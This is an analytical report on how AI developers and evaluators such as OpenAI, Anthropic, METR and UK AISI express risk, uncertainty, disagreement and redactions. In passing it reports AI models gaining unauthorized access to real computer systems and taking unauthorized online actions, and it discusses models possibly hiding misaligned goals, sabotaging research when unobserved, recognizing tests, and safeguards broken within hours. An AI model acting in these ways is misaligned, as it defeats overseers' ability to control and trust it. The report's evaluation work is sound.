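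Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though it accepted that the new safeguards might be robust. Mowshowitz, by contrast, assumed that a team as skilled as UK AISI's could now break the safeguards in "modestly more than six hours".

Transformer is right about the independent evidence, although OpenAI had offered more than an assurance. OpenAI's result shows that the final safeguards stopped attacks testers had already found, but not how long a skilled team would need to find a new one. Mowshowitz's estimate is plausible, since a patch for one technique often doesn't stop others, but he had no measurement of the final configuration either. UK AISI did establish that an earlier version could be broken in six hours.

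### The parts of a useful open question

OpenAI disclosed the gap, but its readers needed more than the disclosure. A useful open question has five parts:

- what is unknown: how long a skilled team would need to break the final safeguards
- why it is unknown: UK AISI received a wrongly configured copy
- which conclusion depends on it: that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of cyberattacks
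- which way the answer could move that conclusion: another quick jailbreak would undermine it, while a long failed attempt would support it
- what test would settle it: a fresh attempt by the same team on the released version.

OpenAI stated the first two in part and left readers to infer the rest. It said it remained committed to working with UK AISI, but did not announce a retest. OpenAI handled a similar gap better in the same card. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had tested versions slightly different from the released one. According to the card, SecureBio plans to rerun its tests on the released model and report any differences as needed.

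Many published open questions are only topics for discussion. For example, UK AISI's account of an international meeting includes the question "What should evaluators prioritise?", which is a reasonable agenda item, but no single test would answer it. UK AISI's question about whether low-budget runs can predict a model's performance at a high budget is much closer to being testable, because researchers could compare the predictions with the results of high-budget runs.

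OpenAI's warning that its GPT-5.5 test results are a lower bound is a good candidate for rewriting because it covers all the capability tests in the card. OpenAI writes that more prompting or training, longer runs or a different harness "could elicit behaviors beyond what we observed". The version below is this report's illustration for cyber capabilities, not OpenAI's wording. It assumes that OpenAI did not train a special version of the model for cyberattacks.

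| Part | Author's illustration |
|---|---|
| What is unknown | Whether GPT-5.5 could build a complete working attack on well-protected software with a larger budget or special training |
| Why | The model worked for several days per campaign, and we did not train a version for this task. UK AISI found that performance on other cyber tests was still rising at its highest budgets. |
| Conclusion affected | Our judgment that GPT-5.5 is below the Critical threshold |
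| Possible effect | Better elicitation could move the model up to Critical. It would not move it below High, the level at which we already treat it. |
| Test | Repeat the campaigns on the same software with ten times the budget and a specially trained version. One working attack that met the definition would overturn our judgment. If progress levelled off without one, we would be more confident in it. |

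### When limitations protect the writer

The longer version still doesn't answer the often fair objection that stated limitations protect their writers more than they inform readers. OpenAI's original warning would be true of almost any capability test of any model. If GPT-5.5 later proved more dangerous than expected, the company could point to the warning, but nobody reading it in April could have used it to decide whether to trust the Critical judgment.

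Writers can check a stated limitation by asking whether the sentence could go into another model's system card unchanged. If it could, they should make it specific or move it to a general note on methods. UK AISI's limitations for Opus 4.6 partly pass this check. The institute warned that it had tested a limited number of scenarios, and that the model might sabotage research only very rarely or only when confident of not being caught. These are reasons why finding no sabotage might be misleading. But the institute offered only "a range of research directions" to address them, so a reader doesn't know what result to look for next.

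Members of the international evaluation network agree that reports should state uncertainties explicitly and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. A list of 30 limitations in no particular order states the uncertainties but makes the main findings harder to understand. Writers can put the few unknowns that could reverse a decision next to the conclusion they affect, and leave the others to an appendix. The appendix is still useful because writers will sometimes misjudge which unknowns matter most, though it can't include a danger that nobody has thought of.

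Naming a follow-up test also makes a limitation less comfortable to report, because readers can later check whether the writer ran it. For example, if OpenAI had promised to repeat the cyber campaigns at ten times the budget, readers could have looked for those runs in its next system card.

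## Words for likelihood and confidence

Many readers will remember only the few words that sum up an evaluation's judgment, even if evaluators report their scores and open questions carefully. A developer may call a risk "very low" or write that it "cannot rule out" a capability. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists rely on similar words, and both professions have published rules for using them.

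### The intelligence and climate scales

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programs that stated levels of confidence without explaining them. The estimate was badly wrong, and in 2004 Congress required checks on whether the agencies' reports expressed uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets standards for all the agencies, set out the current rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

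The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a scale from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Both scales have seven levels but attach different numbers to the same words.

| US intelligence term | Probability | Climate panel term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
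| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

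Intelligence analysts would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while climate scientists would call it "about as likely as not". An AI developer that writes "unlikely" without naming a scale could be using either scale or neither.

The intelligence bands don't overlap, so an analyst whose estimate runs from 70% to 90% has no single term for it. The climate terms do overlap, with "likely" covering everything from 66% up, so authors can choose a wider term when they can't be more exact. Mastrandrea and colleagues call the boundaries "fuzzy" and prefer a probability range or a full distribution when there is enough information for one.

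### Keeping confidence separate

ODNI requires analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment. Confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic. If they state a level of confidence, they must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood.

The rule prevents sentences such as "We have moderate confidence that the model is unlikely to break into a company network." A reader could think "moderate" weakens "unlikely" or describes the evidence. Using two sentences avoids this ambiguity: "The model is unlikely to break into a company network. Our confidence in this judgment is low because only one team tested the model, for two days."

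However, the directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence, so the reason in the second sentence may be more informative than the label.

The climate panel uses a fuller method. Its author teams rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to judge their confidence on a five-point scale from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but the guidance is flexible enough that two teams could assign different levels to the same combination of ratings.

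The grid also affects what authors may report:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Evidence and agreement ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |

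In climate reports, authors who can't assign a confidence level or a likelihood report their ratings of evidence and agreement instead, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they needn't state the confidence. So "likely" without further comment in a climate report implies good evidence for that probability. Few readers would assume the same when an AI company calls something "unlikely".

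Two of the panel's other rules would be useful in AI evaluation. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know, because the phrase means a probability of 33% to 66%. They should also judge how certain a conditional finding is separately from how certain its condition is. For example, an evaluator may be confident that a model with a certain skill could damage a power grid, but much less confident about whether the model being tested has that skill.

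The IPCC kept its 2010 uncertainty guidance for its sixth assessment and doesn't appear to have issued new guidance for the seventh. It scheduled expert review of the seventh assessment's first draft on physical climate science for 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

### How readers interpret the words

A published scale helps only if readers use it. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested whether they do in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Participants read sentences from climate reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports' authors meant. Some could consult the IPCC's scale in a table, while others saw the numerical range beside the term in each sentence.

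People who had only the table interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. When the sentence included the range, people's estimates were closer to the official meanings and they distinguished better between the terms. The pattern was similar across 17 languages.

Some of the shift towards 50% may come from people who answered near the middle because they weren't sure, rather than from a settled idea of what the words mean. Either way, a developer that defines "very unlikely" in an appendix should expect many readers not to apply the definition, and can avoid the problem by writing "very unlikely (less than 10%)" each time.

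Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. Words for the risk of catastrophe are therefore particularly unreliable without numbers.

Admitting uncertainty may reduce trust in developers less than they might fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, either alone or with the uncertainty stated as a numerical range or a verbal caution. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the caution was verbal.

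The result supports giving a range rather than a vague warning. It is weaker evidence about system cards, because the participants read about facts and statistics, not a company's judgment of the danger from its own product. A reader who already distrusts the company may react differently to "we are not sure".

### What "very low" and "low" mean at Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the company's first published rating of the risk that its models' own misaligned actions will contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published later ratings in reports on individual models and in system cards.

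| Date | Source and models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues on models in use that summer | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 5 | "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
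| July 2026 | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 | "very low", but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | Anthropic on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |

By Anthropic's account, the risk rose between October and July, but the label stayed at "very low". Readers could learn of the increase only from the phrase after the label. If "very low" had an upper limit, such as one in a thousand, they could also have seen how much further the risk could rise before the label changed. The section of the Opus 5 card that assigns the rating gives no probability or time period, and no boundary between "very low" and "low".

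The event being rated has also changed. Bowman and colleagues rated the risk of autonomous actions that "substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes". The Opus 5 card refers to "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable, and the September card refers to "catastrophic harm". Significant harm is presumably more common than catastrophe, so the same label may not mean the same level of risk for both. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic intended a difference.

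In the February report that METR reviewed, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. In the September card, Anthropic wrote that it "continue[s]" to assess this risk as low. A reader of only these two documents couldn't tell whether the assessment had changed or Anthropic was using "low" loosely.

Anthropic said it changed its misalignment rating to "low" because it was more uncertain after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these disclosures. On 30 July, the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during an AISI test that deliberately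 gave it internet access.

Anthropic first announced the new rating in its August risk report, which treats risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior that safeguards fail to prevent. By Mowshowitz's account in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's individual claims supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating. He doubted Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehavior, since in one evaluation it had missed 141,006 occasions of unintended internet access until a later review.

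Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.001% chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, although a government would probably prepare for them differently. Because the same expected harm can come from very different likelihoods, a label for expected harm can't be translated into either of the official likelihood scales.

It can also rise when confidence falls. Let *d* be the chance that the company's safety argument is unsound, *r*<sub>sound</sub> the risk if the argument is sound, and *r*<sub>unsound</sub> the risk if it isn't. The overall risk is

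$$r = (1-d)\,r_{\text{sound}} + d\,r_{\text{unsound}}.$$

Suppose the two risks are 0.01% and 2%. If *d* is 1%, the overall risk is about 0.03%. If incidents raise *d* to 10%, the overall risk rises to about 0.21%, seven times as high, even though nobody has found a model with harmful aims. Anthropic may have moved from "very low" to "low" because of a calculation like this, or it may have kept its best estimate and added a margin for caution. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic harm, which is a natural reading of the label. Separate sentences on likelihood and confidence would have shown how much each had changed.

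### "Cannot rule out"

In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, but it gave no probability. "Could not rule out" means only that the evidence has not lowered the probability below the level at which the company would consider the capability ruled out. If that level is 1%, the phrase fits any probability of 1% or more.

Two invented developers show how far apart the cases can be. One starts with a 2% chance that its model has a dangerous skill. The model fails a test that a capable model would fail half the time and an incapable model would always fail. The chance that it has the skill is now

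$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 1} \approx 1\%.$$

The other developer starts with a one-in-three chance. Its model passes a test that 90% of capable models would pass, but so would 30% of incapable ones. The chance becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9}{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.3} = 60\%.$$

Both developers can truthfully write that they "cannot rule out" the skill. A security team reading this sentence from each could not tell that one model probably lacks the skill and the other probably has it.

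For some decisions the difference doesn't matter. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would fully prevent a harm of size *L*, which will otherwise occur with probability *p*. The safeguard is worth having on average if

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the harm would be 200 times as bad as using the safeguard, the break-even probability is 0.5%, so both developers should use it. But if withholding the model would be a fifth as bad as the harm, the break-even probability is 20%, and only the second developer should withhold it. "Cannot rule out" may be enough to justify a minor precaution, but not to choose between a minor precaution and a drastic one.

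Anthropic used clearer wording for one weapons threshold in the Opus 5 card. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed it, and that it was conservatively treating Opus 5 as if it had. This made clear that the classification was a precaution rather than a finding. Anthropic still didn't state how probable it thought the capability was, but this mattered less because the safeguards for it were already in place.

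The same card shows how a company can lose the ability to rule out a danger without learning that the danger is present. Opus 4.6 had already scored roughly at the cutoffs of Anthropic's "rule-out" tests for automating AI research. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer counted the results as evidence that the model was below the company's risk threshold. The scores did not show that the model had crossed that threshold either. Anthropic concluded that it hadn't, again relying mainly on its staff's experience with the model.

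"Inconclusive" can be more informative than "cannot rule out" when evaluators explain why, because their reasons can suggest a better test. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and because the targets were simulated rather than human.

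### The case against numbers

The most common objection to publishing a probability is false precision. A figure such as 0.7% looks like a measurement but may come from a few people discussing their impressions in a meeting. Mastrandrea and colleagues address this in their guidance for the climate panel. For quantities that are poorly understood or can't be measured, they tell authors to rate the evidence and agreement and explain what the answer depends on, without assigning even a confidence level.

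A wide range such as "between 0.1% and 2%" avoids much of the problem, because readers can see how imprecise the estimate is. They can't tell that from "very low". A developer that decides to release a model has also acted as if the risk were below some break-even point, even if it never calculated one. It could at least say whether it thinks the risk is above or below that point.

Critics also object that there is no base rate, since no AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind in question. The usual reply is to break the event into steps, for some of which there is past data. For example, an evaluator could estimate the chance that a model misbehaves seriously, the chance that monitoring misses it, and the chance that the result is catastrophic, then multiply the three.

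The reply only partly succeeds. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 when the errors all point the same way, or typically by about 6.7 when they are independent. The steps may also be connected, since a model that can do great harm may be better at evading monitoring. But an estimate that is right to within a factor of ten would still separate one in a hundred from one in a million, which neither official scale can do. The intelligence scale has no term for anything below 1%, and the climate panel would call both 0.9% and one in a million "exceptionally unlikely". The difference is large for a continuing risk, because a 1% annual chance of catastrophe comes to nearly 10% over a decade.

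Legal exposure is probably a stronger deterrent than either of these. If a company publishes a 2% chance of serious harm and the harm occurs, lawyers and regulators can quote the number as proof that it knew of the risk. Its staff might then avoid writing estimates down, even internally, and the company would make worse decisions. But lawyers can also quote "very low" and ask what evidence the company had for it. A developer could reduce the exposure by publishing its reasoning and decision rule with the estimate, or by giving the number only to a regulator, though customers and the public would then have only the word.

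US intelligence has tried numbers before. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main product lines. The present directive is a compromise, since analysts must use the approved words but each word has a published range. AI developers could adopt the same compromise with a finer scale at the low end, and print the range in the sentence, as Budescu and colleagues' results suggest. A rating of misalignment risk might then read as follows, with invented numbers:

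> We estimate a very low chance (0.1% to 1%) that misaligned actions by our models will contribute substantially to an event that kills more than 100,000 people before the end of 2027. Our confidence in this estimate is low because we found several cases of unauthorized access to outside computers only in a later review.

If the company later changed the range to 1% to 3%, readers would know that its estimate had risen. If it changed only the second sentence, they would know that only its confidence in the estimate had changed.

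## Disagreement between developers, outside evaluators and experts

A phrase such as "very unlikely (less than 10%)" states the judgment of whoever signed the report. When several teams interpret the same evidence differently, the writers have to either report the disagreement or choose wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

### Dissent in group reports

In January 2025, US intelligence agencies updated their assessment of "anomalous health incidents", the unexplained symptoms also known as Havana syndrome. Five of the seven agencies still judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible. Another saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new kind of weapon to harm a small number of American officials or their relatives. The seventh saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used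 it in the reported incidents.

Reporting a five-to-two vote would have hidden the disagreement between the two dissenting agencies, and using a compromise term such as "unlikely" would have obscured that any agency dissented.

The 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, included notes of dissent. A note gives the objection in the objector's own terms, but readers can't tell from it how many of the other experts quietly agree. The 2026 edition describes differences of opinion within its discussion of each subject. For instance, it reports that experts' views on how likely humans are to lose control of AI vary widely. Readers see the disagreement beside the claim it affects, but "vary widely" could describe an even split or one outlier.

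An author can also record dissent in a single line. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much coding tools had raised the output of Anthropic's researchers. He opened by stating that the assumptions and conclusion were his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed, so readers know not to attribute the estimate to METR. He added that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

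### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Unlike members of a panel, who argue over one shared text, an outside evaluator usually comments on a text the developer has already written, so the disagreement appears in a separate review. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It usually agreed with Anthropic's rating but found some of the reasoning behind it weak.

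The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. For each of 16 claims, the reviewers considered whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the analysis was rigorous and whether they agreed. They agreed with 14 claims and "mostly" agreed with two: that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

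METR also graded its objections. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue makes a claim more uncertain without affecting that conclusion, and a critical issue probably would affect it. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, but graded the issue minor because Anthropic had better evidence for the same claim. One significant issue was that the model might hide misaligned goals by leaving them out of its written reasoning. A reader who sees a list of twelve objections can tell from the grades that none would overturn the rating.

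An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine and three. Anthropic had addressed some of them by revising its report, which improved the report but left less of the disagreement visible. In its next two reviews, METR published separate assessments of the text it first received and the revised text, and recommended that readers use the original one.

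In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and accepted its rating of "very low but not negligible". METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened the results. The assessment had also missed some mildly misaligned behavior that METR knew of, and METR inferred that there might be more. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

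### Agreement with the rating but not the evidence

METR's May 2026 review is the clearest example of a reviewer accepting a conclusion but rejecting the argument for it. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model.

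METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative when summarizing the results.

A miscount of one can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and 19 answer no while one leaves the question blank. Reporting "0 of 20" instead of "0 of 19" lowers the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all its researchers who would say yes only from 14.6% to 13.9%. But the person who left the question blank may have been undecided or meant yes, and one yes in 20 would raise the limit to about 22%. Recording the blank as a "no" hides this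 possible dissent from readers.

METR's more serious objection was to Anthropic's argument itself, which concentrated on whether AI could take over research completely. METR argued that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do that, and that the speed-up could contribute to the same danger. It recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

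METR wrote that, based only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The weeks of uneventful public use that METR cited in March also came after release. METR's agreement therefore supports the rating, but not Anthropic's grounds for it at the time. The lack of public reports is also weaker evidence than the test results, because a company that had automated some of its research might not announce it.

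According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that readers saw only in summary: internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details.

Anthropic published its second risk report in August. That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarized METR's response as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

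The same section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may catch errors that people miss, but Claude can hardly count as an independent reviewer of whether it is dangerous.

### How much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was accelerating the company's research, a question METR had raised in May. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

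Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of its access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and documents about research that AI had done by itself. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, whose scope, agreed beforehand, excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

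METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

Other figures for the speed-up were also in circulation:

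| Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's estimate from the index, including those models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's estimates under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate when it included every developer's models |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgment on well-specified tasks |
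| About 12 | Staff members' estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model |

The confidence interval goes no lower than 1.5, but other defensible choices lower the estimate to 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons why including every developer's models gives only 1.4. The figures for Anthropic's early models may have been too low, in which case the estimate of 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the industry-wide figure a poor guide to Anthropic.

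METR's overall judgment has a wider range because it accounts for problems with the index. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. However, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

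Most of the METR staff who worked on the project thought that progress had roughly doubled, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions internal disagreement as well as uncertainty. "Most" could mean three people in five or nine in ten, so a count like the one the intelligence agencies published would have been more informative.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the contributions of AI and other factors add together, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

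The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that 12 was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff had put little effort into their answers and that one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

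In fact the polls may not contradict the estimate of 2. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of someone's work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}.$$

If staff were thinking of the tasks they give to AI, and those tasks make up 55% of their work, a twelvefold speedup on them would double overall speed. Even a far larger speedup on those tasks could not raise overall speed above about 2.2 times the original, because the other 45% of the work would take as long as before. Nobody knows whether staff understood the question this way.

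A survey that METR (2026) published in May gives another reason for caution. Participants reported that AI had made them work a median of three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone may produce far more code with AI without all of it being valuable.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the day it released the assessment, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers had read both the public version of the August report and a private one. They agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly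 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI has sped up its research. Publicly, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

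METR's criticism is fair. Anthropic's sentence was literally consistent with its estimate, but a reader would hardly guess from it that the estimate was 1.97 and not 1.3. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so nobody could have known whether the true value was above or below 2. Anthropic's concern that its estimate might be too high was a good reason to publish both the estimate and the concern.

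Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied in a post on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had complete independence to form them. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to say by exactly how much. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. In the reply as ETV Bharat prints it, he does not address the wording of the August report.

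### Redaction statements

Readers could check little of the November assessment. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this in a redaction statement, a note on what was withheld from a report, who withheld it and whether the conclusions depend on it.

A thorough statement also assesses whether the redactions were justified. In its October 2025 review, METR considered four aspects of Anthropic's redactions:

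- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR accepted the stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them were material to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were small that time, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. METR considered two of the withheld items important to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic described both in general terms so that readers knew what kind of evidence was missing.

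Under the general policy METR set out in October 2026, when a developer can redact a report, METR keeps the right to disclose whether the developer did so and whether any finding depends significantly on the removed material. The table compares four redaction statements from 2026, including one from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studies how four companies use AI agents internally.

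| METR document | What the companies could do | What the redaction statement tells readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact their own non-public information, but not block the report | Except where noted, no other redacted information was important to the conclusions |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Review of the section on automated research, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | The review describes every redaction that was important to the conclusions |
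| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic's powers were greatest in the case with the most reassuring-sounding statement, "Anthropic redacted nothing." Reviewers who know that a company can block publication may leave things out before the company asks. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text, which partly addresses this concern, but no statement can show what a reviewer decided not to write in the first place.

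McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This argument is stronger for methods than for measurements, because a competitor could copy a training technique but would gain much less from a more precise estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing. According to KSL, the redactions also limited METR's ability to communicate such estimates.

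### What readers can infer from withheld evidence

METR acknowledged that its assessment did not give the public enough evidence to reach its own conclusions, and that people would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. How far a reader should move towards METR's conclusion then depends on how often METR would reach it by mistake:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{METR reports a doubling} \mid \text{progress doubled})}{P(\text{METR reports a doubling} \mid \text{it did not})}.$$

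Suppose two readers think that METR would report a doubling 90% of the time if it had happened and 30% of the time if it had not. A report of a doubling should then triple each reader's odds that it happened, moving one who began at 50% to 75% and one who began at 20% to about 43%. If they could see the evidence, they could argue about it and might converge, but if it is withheld they can only argue about how reliable METR is.

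METR's overall judgment of about 2 (range 1.3 to 3) is close to the estimate of 1.9 from the public index (interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the withheld evidence can't have strongly supported a very different number unless METR gave it little weight. The evidence probably had more effect on METR's confidence, since the staff came to believe there had been a marked acceleration even though METR considered one surprising.

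Mowshowitz goes further and takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was free to publish. That may be so, but the redacted evidence seems more mixed than conclusive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together.

The redactions matter most for METR's forecast of further progress. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. METR said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail, and that it was not confident in its latest view. Readers can't see which details led to those changes, so they can't judge whether further detail might change METR's view again.

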